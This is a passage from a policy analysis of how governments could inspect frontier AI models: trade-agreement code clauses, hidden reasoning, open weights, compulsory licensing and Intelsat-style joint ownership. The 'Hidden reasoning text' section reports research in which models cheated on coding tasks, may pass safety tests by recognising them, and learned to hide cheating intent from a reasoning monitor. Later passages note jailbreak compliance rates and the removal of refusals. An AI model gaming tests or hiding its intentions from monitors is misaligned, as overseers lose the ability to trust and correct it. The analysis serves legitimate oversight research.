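The American agreement best supports the critics' fears. Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia may not require American companies to provide "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. A frontier model's weights and training methods would probably count. Yet the exception for regulators mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, it would let a Malaysian regulator investigating a chatbot demand the code but not the weights. The exception also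 refers to a "specific" investigation or inspection, so it may not cover routine testing of every new model before release.

The agreement also requires Malaysia to consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". A deal on inspecting AI could conceivably count. No tribunal would settle a disagreement about the wording. If consultations failed, either government could act under its own law, and the United States could impose tariffs to protect its economic or national security.

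*Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, counts ten such American agreements, with countries including Argentina, Bangladesh and Indonesia. Each takes effect only once both sides have completed their legal procedures. All ten forbid discrimination against American digital services. American companies make most frontier models, so a safety rule for these models would fall largely on them. A government would therefore be wise to apply the rule to Chinese models on the same terms.

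The European agreements give regulators much broader access to source code. The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore preserves the right of regulators and conformity assessment bodies, which check products against legal standards, to demand source code "either prior to or following" its sale. Accepted purposes include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The Australia–EU free trade agreement (2026) lets authorities see code "at any time" for an inspection or investigation. ERIA, a research institute that advises South-East Asian governments, sees a general move from blanket bans towards exceptions for regulators.

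Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, is more pessimistic about the Indian text. She argues that India could demand code only once a case was under way, and so could not test lending or medical systems before companies deployed them. The chapter on *Digital Trade* (2026) that India's Department of Commerce published does not support such a narrow reading, since it lets regulators require source code as a condition of import or sale. Her point that the exception benefits the EU more than India is stronger, because a government can use it only to enforce its own laws. The EU already has the AI Act, while India would need comparable legislation to make much use of the exception. She also regrets that the text does not make companies keep logs of what their systems did, though it doesn't stop India from requiring them itself.

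The source code used to train and run a frontier model reveals little about what the model can do. Testers learn more about whether it can help with a cyberattack, for example, by giving it the task. A clause that covers only source code does not prevent a government from requiring such tests. It also does not clearly protect the model's weights, because nobody wrote them. Agreements that extend the ban to all proprietary knowledge are a more serious obstacle.

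A clause might also discourage a government from regulating even if the government would win the legal argument. Fontanela and colleagues expect this to happen most in the global South, where governments have less money and expertise to defend a rule against a large company or its home state. They acknowledge that their study is not empirical. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, the think-tank group attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, reaches a similar conclusion, drawing partly on the work of the Indian organisation IT for Change. It recommends that G20 members renegotiate source-code rules and predicts that some companies will threaten to leave countries that demand more openness. In its example from Lagos, however, Uber first refused to share trip data with the government but later agreed.

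The best evidence of such an effect comes from the EU, a strong regulator. Irion (2022) examined whether source-code clauses leave governments enough freedom to oversee algorithms. Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, later obtained internal European Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to the press report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the documents showed that the Commission had restricted access to source code in its planned AI rules because of a digital trade agreement. No company had to sue for this to happen. The effect was limited, however, since the AI Act as adopted still allows the Commission to request a general-purpose model's source code when it evaluates the model.

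### Hidden reasoning text

Developers also withhold evidence by limiting what their products display. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly citing competitive advantage. Google and Anthropic have since shown summaries too. Hiding the full text makes a model harder to copy through distillation.

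Showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning also makes the model harder to test from an ordinary account. A model may pass a safety test because it is safe, or because it recognised the test and behaved accordingly. The full reasoning sometimes shows which, but a summary can leave out the sentence that shows this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results.

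The same experiments give a reason not to show customers the model's reasoning. When the researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. A company that shows raw reasoning to the public will want it to look polite and harmless, but training the model to produce such text could remove evidence of its intentions. OpenAI made a related argument when it released o1, saying it wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to comply with its policies.

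This is a good argument for hiding a model's reasoning from customers, but not from overseers. A public institute could read the full text in confidence without pressuring the company to tidy it up. If the company refuses to share it, outsiders must trust the company's own reading of its most revealing evidence. Hiding the text also only partly protects against copying, because people distilling a model can ask it to write out reasoning for a finished answer, as they did with Claude.

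### Publishing the weights

Some critics would avoid all these obstacles by having developers publish their models. Kilic argues that openness lets outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities. With the weights, an overseer in any country can test a model without permission from its owner or the owner's government. The overseer can repeat another institute's tests on exactly the same model, read its full reasoning text, examine its internal calculations and retrain it to see what it can do without its refusals. The owner cannot close the overseer's account or quietly change the model during testing.

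The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. The models' weights were openly available, so the Chinese government could not prevent the evaluation. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. No foreign institute could test the weights of a leading closed American model in this way without the developer's agreement.

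In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. All six have published the weights of at least some of their models. The agencies regard the spread of these models' abilities as a loss to the United States, but an overseer in a third country can inspect the published models more easily than the American ones the companies allegedly copied.

Even when developers publish a model's weights, they usually keep the training data and methods secret. Running a very large model also takes expensive chips and skilled staff, which many governments lack. A regulator in a poor country might learn more from supervised access to a hosted model than from weights it cannot run.

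The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. If an overseer finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model the same day, but a developer that has published the weights can only ask people to stop using them. As with stolen weights, anyone with a copy can remove the trained refusals. Governments lose control as well. The American export directive of June 2026 could cut foreigners off from hosted models, but it would not have affected weights they had already downloaded.

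The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes open weights as a significant benefit to researchers and to users with few resources. It also warns that developers cannot recall the weights once released, that safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

Defenders of openness reply that critics should count only the risk that publishing a model adds. If people can already download a similarly capable model, publishing another changes little for an attacker and gives overseers something new to study. This argument is reasonable for models well behind the frontier, but it fails for the most capable ones, which overseers most need to examine, because by definition nobody can yet download an equivalent.

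Publishing a model's weights also grants much more access than oversight requires, since it lets everyone inspect, use and copy the model when an inspector only needs to examine it. Hattingh wants more disclosure than the American statutes require, but suggests that a law could keep exempting weights. A developer could compromise by publishing each model's weights a year or two after its release, once stronger models had replaced it. Researchers would benefit greatly, but an overseer would be checking the model long after the public had started using it.

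## The view that governments should be able to override an owner's rights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access, but the developer decides whether to do it. Some legal scholars want governments to be able to order a company to share its secrets with one named recipient, who would have to pay for them and keep them confidential.

The idea comes from medicine. Gurgula and Hull proposed it in *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* (2021) to speed up the production of Covid-19 vaccines. Gurgula and McDonagh developed it into a detailed plan for British legislation in *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (2025). Levine and Sarnoff argue in *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing* that American law already allows much of it. None of these scholars proposes it for AI models, although several suggest climate technology as another candidate. A compulsory licence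 for a frontier model would therefore extend their work, and some parts of that work apply to AI much better than others.

### Why a patent licence was not enough

Most conventional pills contain small molecules that a competent chemist can analyse and copy, so a competitor with permission to use the patent can usually make the pills without the owner's help. Vaccines and many newer medicines are larger and more complex. Companies patent parts of them but keep much of the manufacturing process secret, so a government that licenses every patent may still be unable to get the medicine made. Six of the ten best-selling medicines of 2022 were large-molecule products, according to Gurgula and McDonagh.

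The South African company Afrigen ran into this problem in 2021. Moderna had promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing secrets. Afrigen had to work out details such as mixing times itself, with some help from American government scientists. In February 2022 it announced its own version of the vaccine, which then needed separate clinical trials. Levine and Sarnoff believe compelled sharing would have brought vaccines to Africa sooner, though they admit they can only speculate how much sooner.

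Supporters of this view argue that trade secrets exist because governments choose to protect them, so the protection should serve the public as well as the holder. Courts occasionally reason the same way. Gurgula and Hull cite an American case in which a judge made a software company give a hospital's outside contractor confidential access to its program. The judge decided that the public had a greater interest in medical care than in enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

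This argument applies to frontier models at least as well as to vaccines. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and the owner's commercial interest seems a poor reason to keep them from learning about it. However, the argument justifies only the access needed to reduce the danger.

Governments already have some powers to override owners' rights. The US Defense Production Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, which Levine and Sarnoff read as covering manufacturing knowledge. They propose adding an emergency exception to federal trade secret law to remove any doubt. Competition authorities also order companies to share know-how, usually as a condition of a merger or to settle a case. Gurgula and McDonagh cite a count of 37 such American cases, ten of them in medical technology.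 The closest digital parallel they mention is the EU's Data Act, which can require a company to share data containing trade secrets if the recipient shows that it will keep them secret.

Even so, lawmakers who considered a general power after the pandemic decided against it. The European Commission included one in its 2023 proposal on compulsory licensing in a crisis, but the text that EU negotiators agreed in 2025 left it out. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, adopted the same year, also left it out.

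### What a compulsory licence would contain

Under Gurgula and McDonagh's plan, a manufacturer that wants a company's secrets applies to the government. The manufacturer must show that it has the facilities and experience to make the product and that it is acting in good faith. The government can reject an applicant that seems to be applying only to learn a rival's secrets. If the government approves the application, it orders the company to hand over whatever the manufacturer needs to make that one product, including samples. Governments could also use this power outside emergencies, such as when a medicine was too expensive.

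The recipient must keep the information secure and stop using it once the government declares that the need has passed. The government sets the payment. As benchmarks, Gurgula and McDonagh mention a World Health Organization guideline of 2 to 4% of the product's price for patents and a norm of about 6% in voluntary technology agreements. On a $10 dose, these would give the owner between 20 and 60 cents. Such percentages don't help in pricing an AI overseer's access, because the overseer sells nothing. A fee for the developer's time and computing costs would make more sense.

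An owner that refused to comply would face a fine. If the recipient broke the terms, Gurgula and McDonagh would mainly require it to pay damages, because a court order to stop might interrupt the supply of medicine. Damages would be the wrong priority for a frontier model. If a recipient were careless with the weights, a court would need to stop it immediately, since damages would compensate the owner but not anyone harmed by a stolen copy.

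Gurgula and Hull acknowledge the risk of leaks. They would make the government guarantee the recipient's promises and compensate the owner for any breach, but they warn that a government might avoid paying by claiming sovereign immunity. Departing employees are the most likely source of a leak, and local courts may do little to restrain them. Once a secret reaches a competitor or the public, there is no simple way to make it secret again.

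Documents may not be enough either, because engineers often have to show a recipient's staff how a process works. It is hard to imagine a government forcing a company's employees to spend months training people abroad, though Gurgula and Hull suggest that video calls could help.

The template is a 2017 American court order that settled a competition case against the drug company Mallinckrodt. The company had to hand over its manufacturing records for a complex hormone drug, let the recipient visit its factories, and make staff available to answer questions. The order also provided for an independent monitor. The case is good evidence that a government can make a company transfer complicated know-how. But the licence was permanent, so the case does not show whether a government could take the knowledge back.

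### Whether TRIPS allows it

Article 21 of TRIPS, which bans compulsory licences of trade marks, also supports 't Hoen's view that the agreement allows compulsory licensing of know-how. TRIPS contains no such ban for trade secrets, and Levine and Sarnoff reason that if silence were enough to prohibit compulsory licensing, the drafters would not have needed an explicit ban for trade marks. They add that because treaties restrict states' freedom, tribunals are reluctant to find restrictions that the text does not contain.

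Receiving secrets under a government order is not dishonest in the sense of Article 39, but a manufacturer might behave dishonestly later, for example by using the secrets to develop a rival product. Gurgula and McDonagh would forbid this in the licence.

The drafters probably did not mean to let governments take secrets on looser terms than patents, though, because disclosure can destroy a secret but not a patent. No WTO panel has settled what Article 39 forbids. A cautious government would copy the safeguards in Article 31, as Gurgula and McDonagh largely do.

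The legal case is also somewhat weaker for AI than for medicines. Gurgula and McDonagh rely partly on the 2001 Doha Declaration, in which WTO members agreed that TRIPS should not stop them from protecting public health. A government could cite the declaration if a model helped people make dangerous viruses, but probably not if it helped them break into banks.

A government could also rely on Article 73, which lets it take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in war or another "emergency in international relations". Levine and Sarnoff think this leaves the judgment largely to the government. But in 2019 a WTO panel applied the same words from another agreement to a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did. Article 73 might therefore cover an order issued during a cyberattack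 by a hostile state, but probably not a permanent rule that inspectors must test every new model.

### Complaints when nobody has broken a rule

A government can comply with TRIPS and still face a challenge at the WTO. In a "non-violation" complaint, one member accuses another of depriving it of benefits it expected from an agreement, without alleging a breach. Article 64 of TRIPS provides for these complaints, but members long suspended them through a moratorium renewed at successive ministerial conferences. Shortly before the 2026 conference, Kilic (2026) warned in *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose* that the complaints could be used against compulsory licences. If India ordered an American developer to license a model, for example, the United States could argue that India had frustrated the company's reasonable commercial expectations.

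The conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended on 30 March 2026 without renewing the moratorium. Experts disagree about the consequences. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), in *Pending the Moratorium*, argue that members still cannot bring these complaints, because Article 64 first requires ministers to approve rules on the complaints' scope and procedure. Gervais, in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, calls the implications "real, if nuanced". Gopakumar, in *The looming spectre of ‘non-violation complaints’*, fears for supplies of generic medicines.

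The moratorium is probably still lapsed. The WTO's General Council, which can act between ministerial conferences, made no concrete decisions at a two-day meeting in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

A government that overrides an owner's rights faces a real but limited risk. Under the WTO's general rules, a member that loses a non-violation case does not have to withdraw its measure, although it should offer some adjustment, such as compensation. AI companies also have a reason to want the moratorium back. Many of them defend training on copyrighted works as fair use under American law, and Kilic points out that foreign governments could challenge fair use with the same kind of complaint.

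### What the American constitution requires

Trade secrets have had constitutional protection since the Monsanto case, but the government may still take them for public use without the owner's consent if it pays just compensation.

Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* how courts decide whether a regulation has taken property. A regulation that destroys all the property's economic value automatically counts as a taking. Otherwise, a court considers how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether it resembles a classic seizure of property, a test Musser describes as often mysterious.

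The two judges who struck down the Massachusetts tobacco law in *Philip Morris v Reilly* disagreed about which test to use. One thought that making a company publish a secret destroys the secret's whole value. The other thought that the automatic rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the broader test anyway. The law gave the companies no way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their data before they could go to court. Musser recommends that AI laws include a similar procedure.

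A confidential compulsory licence should therefore survive more easily than a duty to publish, because the secret keeps its value and the owner gets paid. The main argument would be about the price. A developer loses little when inspectors examine its model in confidence, but it could lose a large part of its income if it had to give the weights to a company that sells access to them.

xAI has already tried the takings argument against a disclosure law. In December 2025 it sued California over a statute that makes developers publish general information about their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. The company appealed. The ruling leaves open what would happen if a state demanded more detail. Musser thinks that the state might defend a demand for safety testing information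 by citing the extra freedom that courts allow in emergencies and in protecting public health.

These rules bind only American authorities. A British order would have to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, and Gurgula and McDonagh expect a limited, confidential and paid transfer to count as proportionate. Foreign owners might also sue under investment treaties, but the four British treaties Gurgula and McDonagh sampled allow expropriation for a public purpose if the government follows due process and pays compensation.

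### A pill and a frontier model

Suppose a government wants one local company to supply a simple patented pill and another to run a foreign developer's frontier model. The two companies would need very different things from the owners.

| What the local company needs | Simple pill | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | A patent licence | Mainly a licence of trade secrets |
| The product | A pill it can buy and analyse | The weights, which only the developer holds |
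| A way to make or run it | Its own manufacturing process | Serving software that runs the weights across many chips and handles users' requests |
| Equipment | A drug factory | A large cluster of AI chips |
| Safeguards | Proof to a regulator that the copy matches the original | The model's trained refusals, plus separate filters and monitoring for misuse |
| Staff knowledge | Little or none from the owner | Help with installation, known faults and safety testing |
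| An end to the arrangement | It stops making the pill | It deletes every copy of the weights |

Making the pill takes little beyond legal permission, but a government cannot obtain the model without the developer's active cooperation. A licence would not supply the computing power either, so the government would have to find the chips itself, perhaps from a country that restricts their export.

Safeguards would be an even bigger problem. The developer could no longer watch for misuse of the local company's copy, and its later fixes would not reach that copy unless the licence required regular updates. The company's engineers could also remove the model's refusals, even if the licence prohibited it.

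A model is in one respect easier to transfer than a vaccine. Someone who receives a vaccine recipe still has to build a production line and learn to run it, but a model's weights are a finished product. A company with the right chips and software could start using them quickly, without the training data or methods. For the same reason, the transfer is much harder to reverse. Inspectors can see whether a vaccine factory has stopped production, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

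### Copying and inspection

Campaigners for compulsory licences of medicines want more companies to make them, because each competent manufacturer adds to the supply and may lower the price. An AI overseer usually wants to find out what a model can do, and a second copy helps little with this if the developer lets testers work properly on its own computers. A second copy also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. If the tests show that the model is dangerous, the overseer will want fewer copies of it.

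Levine and Sarnoff argue that American states could compel companies to share secrets even with foreign firms, "so long as it does not involve sharing inherently dangerous products". A frontier model that could help with a biological attack might well fall under that exception.

Ordinary drug approval is a better precedent for AI oversight than compulsory licensing. To sell a medicine in Britain, a company must submit manufacturing and clinical data to the medicines regulator, including material it regards as secret. The campaign for compulsory licences is about whether competitors should get such secrets too. Many AI overseers still lack the power to require confidential information, and governments could grant it without giving anything to a competitor. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission this power. If even a regulator's staff should not see certain material, a government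 could borrow from English patent courts, which sometimes let only the parties' outside lawyers see confidential documents.

A compulsory licence makes more sense for a country that wants to use a model. If a country's hospitals or network defenders came to depend on an American model, its government might want a copy that the US government could not cut off. That concern is reasonable, but it is about security of supply, and a government should not present it as a need to check the model's safety.

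A power to compel inspection might help overseers even if they rarely used it. Gurgula and McDonagh expect the threat of a compulsory licence to push companies towards voluntary agreements, as they believe it did with HIV medicines. A developer that knew an overseer could order an inspection would have a similar reason to negotiate.

The threat works only if the government can enforce it against the owner. Gurgula and McDonagh concede that they have no complete solution for a company that keeps its secrets entirely overseas, though Britain might be able to fine its local subsidiary. A frontier developer's home country could also use export rules to stop it from handing over a model's weights. An order to let British testers examine the model on the developer's own computers would be easier to obey. The EU can make inspection a condition of selling in its large market, but a small country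 that tried the same might lose access to the product.

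## The view that states should own models jointly and share the income

A government that inspects a foreign model, by agreement or by order, learns what the model can do. If it dislikes what it finds, it can keep the model out of its own market, but it cannot stop the owner from selling it elsewhere or training a stronger one. The case for joint ownership is that foreign governments will have a dependable say in those decisions only if they own part of the model. As owners, they could vote on a release beforehand instead of only objecting afterwards. They would also receive some of the income.

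The main proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that could do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. They focus more on the risk of one country dominating the rest than on access for safety testers, so readers must infer from the proposed rules what an overseer would gain. Two of the three proposals below discuss the satellite organisation Intelsat as a precedent.

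### How Intelsat began

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) traces Intelsat to the space race. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, told its regulator in 1960 that it planned its own satellite network. Officials expected that network to serve mainly rich countries, and they wanted one that would win friends in the developing world. President Kennedy announced a global system in the 1961 speech that also proposed the moon landing.

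In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company mandated to build a satellite communications system with other countries. Telephone carriers and the public each held half its shares. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that set up Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

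The United States could have built the satellites without partners, and COMSAT had ordered the first one before anybody signed the agreement. But imposing the system on other countries would have spoiled its propaganda value, and the ground stations needed permission from foreign governments. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

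### Votes and returns

Each member's quota set its share of the costs and satellites and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61%. Hadshar gives 60.1%, probably by mistake, since the nineteen listed quotas add up to 100% only if the American quota is 61%. Members who joined later could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6% (Hadshar says 50.5%).

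With more than half the votes, the United States could carry any ordinary decision alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the charges to users, needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 points. For some of these, such as contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee could not agree within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, and Britain, the second-largest member, held 8.4. The United States could therefore eventually overcome opposition from a united Europe on those decisions, but only with support from other members. Hadshar notes that the committee made most decisions unanimously.

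The income came from charges for using the satellites, which covered running costs, repaid the members' capital over time and paid them a return on it. Germany, with a quota of 6.1%, would have put up $12.2 million of the estimated $200 million cost and received 6.1% of the payments on capital. A later operating agreement, published by the Government of Malta, required the board to set the return as close as possible to the cost of borrowing on world markets, after allowing for risk. Members therefore earned roughly what a lender would, whereas a share in an AI company's profits could be worth far more or nothing.

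### Who owned the inventions

Hadshar lists free access to all inventions and technical data among the benefits of membership. The actual rule, in Article 10 of the agreement that members signed alongside the treaty, was narrower. Imagine that an American contractor invented a better antenna while building an Intelsat satellite. Unless the committee decided otherwise:

- The contractor had to disclose the antenna to Intelsat's committee.
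- A French company could use the design without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and the equipment that controlled them.
- If the antenna incorporated an amplifier that the contractor already owned, the committee would try to secure the French company's right to use that too, on "fair and reasonable terms" and only as far as necessary.
- Inventions concerning rockets stayed outside the rule altogether. The same rockets could carry nuclear warheads.

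The members owned the satellites in shares that matched their quotas. Article 10 gives members a right to use the patented antenna, but ownership of the patent depends on the individual contract and the relevant national law, so a contractor could apparently keep the patent.

For an AI project, a similar clause would require a contractor to disclose its new training methods to the member governments and let companies in all their countries use them. In principle, those companies would be allowed to use the methods only for the joint model. That limit would be very hard to enforce, because training methods leak easily and are harder to recognise in another company's model than an antenna design is in another company's satellite.

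### How the American share fell and joint ownership ended

In return for favourable terms in 1964, the United States promised to renegotiate. In October 1967 it proposed capping any member's votes at 50%, according to a paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, but it had to accept a lower cap. The permanent treaty, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force in 1973 and capped every member at 40%, however much it used the system. The treaty also made Intelsat itself the owner of the satellites and created an assembly in which each state had one vote, though the assembly mostly made recommendations.

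Important decisions of the new board needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could block them. But a proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, however many votes they held. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a proposal. COMSAT also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

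Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. The rich members stopped supporting it, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill. The members privatised it in 2001. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to protect the states' interests, including the orbital positions and radio frequencies they call their "Common Heritage". ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) says that several of these positions have been lost in recent years. Four days before stronger protections took effect, the national administration responsible for the most recently lost position asked to cancel it.

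Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a strategic technology, and even accept a smaller share of the vote later. It is weaker evidence that shared control lasts, and it provides little evidence about dangerous uses, because governments kept their military satellites outside the organisation. Hadshar accepts that the military uses of AGI will matter more than those of satellites and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies.

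### Three proposals for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat most closely. Forethought, a research organisation, published the plan in January as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong. An intergovernmental project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it approved. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

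The project would own everything it developed, including the models. This goes further than Intelsat's rule, which left ownership to be settled by contract. The draft treaty covers ownership in one sentence and does not specify what would happen to the methods a company brought to the project. Anthropic or OpenAI would surely ask about this, and Intelsat's "fair and reasonable terms" might be a starting point for an answer.

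In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would leave models in private hands but let foreign citizens and governments buy shares in the companies, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others; in his illustration, a thousand shares of the top class have as many votes as a million ordinary ones. The home state would still regulate the company but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreign shareholders out. Bostrom thinks the current arrangement is already fairly close to this.

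A third design lets allies take part in the project but gives them no vote. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies share the cost of training frontier models. He considers several voting systems and rejects them because they might produce deadlock or let others outvote the United States. The US government would decide after notifying or consulting the allies, who could complain or leave.

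| | Forethought | Bostrom | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | An intergovernmental project | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | A partnership of governments and companies, with shares left open |
| Votes | By equity, with higher thresholds for major decisions | By number and class of shares | None for allies |
| Income | By investment, with 10% of equity reserved for all countries that follow the rules | Dividends and rising share prices, with the home state collecting most of the company's tax | To be negotiated, with companies able to profit |
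| Weights | Encrypted and split among the founders, if that is technically feasible | Held by the company, possibly with some copies abroad | Held in the United States, possibly with copies for licensed bodies in allied countries |

Belfield's plan provides for the most inspection, although it gives allies no votes. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the partnership and anyone who received the weights. Under Bostrom's plan, shareholders would get no special right to test a model. A foreign government could vote for directors, regulate the product at home or, if the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, sue the company in an American court for neglecting that duty.

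### One vote under Forethought's rules

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the equity, and the other founders share 15%. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. The remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority.

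The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. These seem to include the budget and the timing of a training run, if the run complied with a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The draft does not list access for outside inspectors among the major decisions either, so the United States could apparently refuse it alone.

Releasing a model is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Suppose the United States wants to release a model that Germany thinks could help hackers. Suppose also that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders each hold about 1.9% of the shares.

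- The United States alone has 52%, which is 14.7 points short.
- With five other founders it has enough founders but only 61.4% of the votes, so it needs another 5.3 points from countries outside the founding group.
- With all eight other founders it has 67% and just succeeds without anybody else.
- If Germany refuses and no country outside the group helps, it has 65.1% and fails.

Germany could thus stop the release, but only if the outsiders stayed away. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48% of the vote. If the danger appeared after the release, and withdrawing a model also counted as a major decision, the allies could not force a withdrawal by voting. They might use the kill switches that Forethought proposes for the project's data centres. Forethought says that the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to these,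 but it doesn't say whether one leader could act alone.

The calculation changes if companies buy shares, because Forethought's plan gives companies no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test without any allies. It would still need the founders' separate approval under Forethought's summary of the plan, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. This would be easy to correct in the draft, and an ally should insist on the correction before paying.

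The example also suggests that a state can have influence without owning a share. Germany's power comes from the voting thresholds and from its part of the encryption key, which the project could not use without six founders. A company with 10% of the equity would earn more than Germany but have no vote. Governments could write the same vetoes into a treaty without buying anything. However, joint investment gives them a way to pay for the vetoes, which the United States has little reason to grant for free.

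### The countries left out

The list of nine founding members leaves out most of the world, including India, Brazil and every country in Africa. Forethought calls its list unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. Non-members in good standing would receive cheap access to some models, promises that members would not use AI against their sovereignty, and the reserved 10% of equity. The project would exclude all other non-members from trade in AI.

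The reserved equity would give individual countries only small stakes. Half would be split equally among countries and half according to population. Nigeria, with roughly 3% of the world's people, would receive less than 0.2% of the total. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. China could buy a larger stake as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to encourage China to join.

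Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would also have very little influence in his model, but asks what the realistic alternative is. A nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, he scores such a project at 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at around 0.90 to 0.92. This improvement is small, and the scores measure wealth and influence in general. A Kenyan pension fund's shares would do almost nothing to help a Kenyan regulator find out whether a model is safe.

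Intelsat also began with a small group and then admitted nearly any country. Forethought proposes interim rules like Intelsat's, which governments would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Europeans in Intelsat could expect better terms later because their technology was catching up, but Hadshar concedes that the United States may be less willing to promise a renegotiation if it expects its AI lead to grow. A country that joined on poor terms could then have less bargaining power at the second negotiation than at the first.

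### Power in a single project

Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. A monopoly over the world's most powerful technology would also attract anyone who wants to abuse it. Forethought accepts that regulated private companies would spread power more widely, but argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single democracy, because each member fears the others and will demand safeguards.

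Belfield adds that power was already concentrated when he wrote, because only four or five companies and their partners could afford to work at the frontier. The partnership he proposes might reduce perhaps four projects to one, and he would want Congress and the courts to supervise it. Bostrom prefers to keep the company and the government apart so that each can check the other. This separation is an advantage for an overseer. When states own a model, the officials who judge its safety work for the same governments that sell it, so an outside inspector becomes more necessary. It is a separate question whether the income would make those governments lenient.

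Joint ownership could also be slow. Intelsat's founders needed two years to agree on interim rules, and the permanent rules took another four years from the opening conference to their entry into force. AI developers can release several models in that time. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) answers that other countries should have influence over only a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. This would help, but the allies would get less for their money. The United States would decide several safety questions, such as when to let inspectors in.

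### Whether the United States would join

The United States already has the leading companies, so it is not obvious why it would share them. Forethought argues that allies could help cover the cost, supply talented researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every frontier chipmaker needs, which gives the Netherlands more leverage than any European country had over satellites. Allies could also threaten to withhold such equipment, close their markets or start a rival project.

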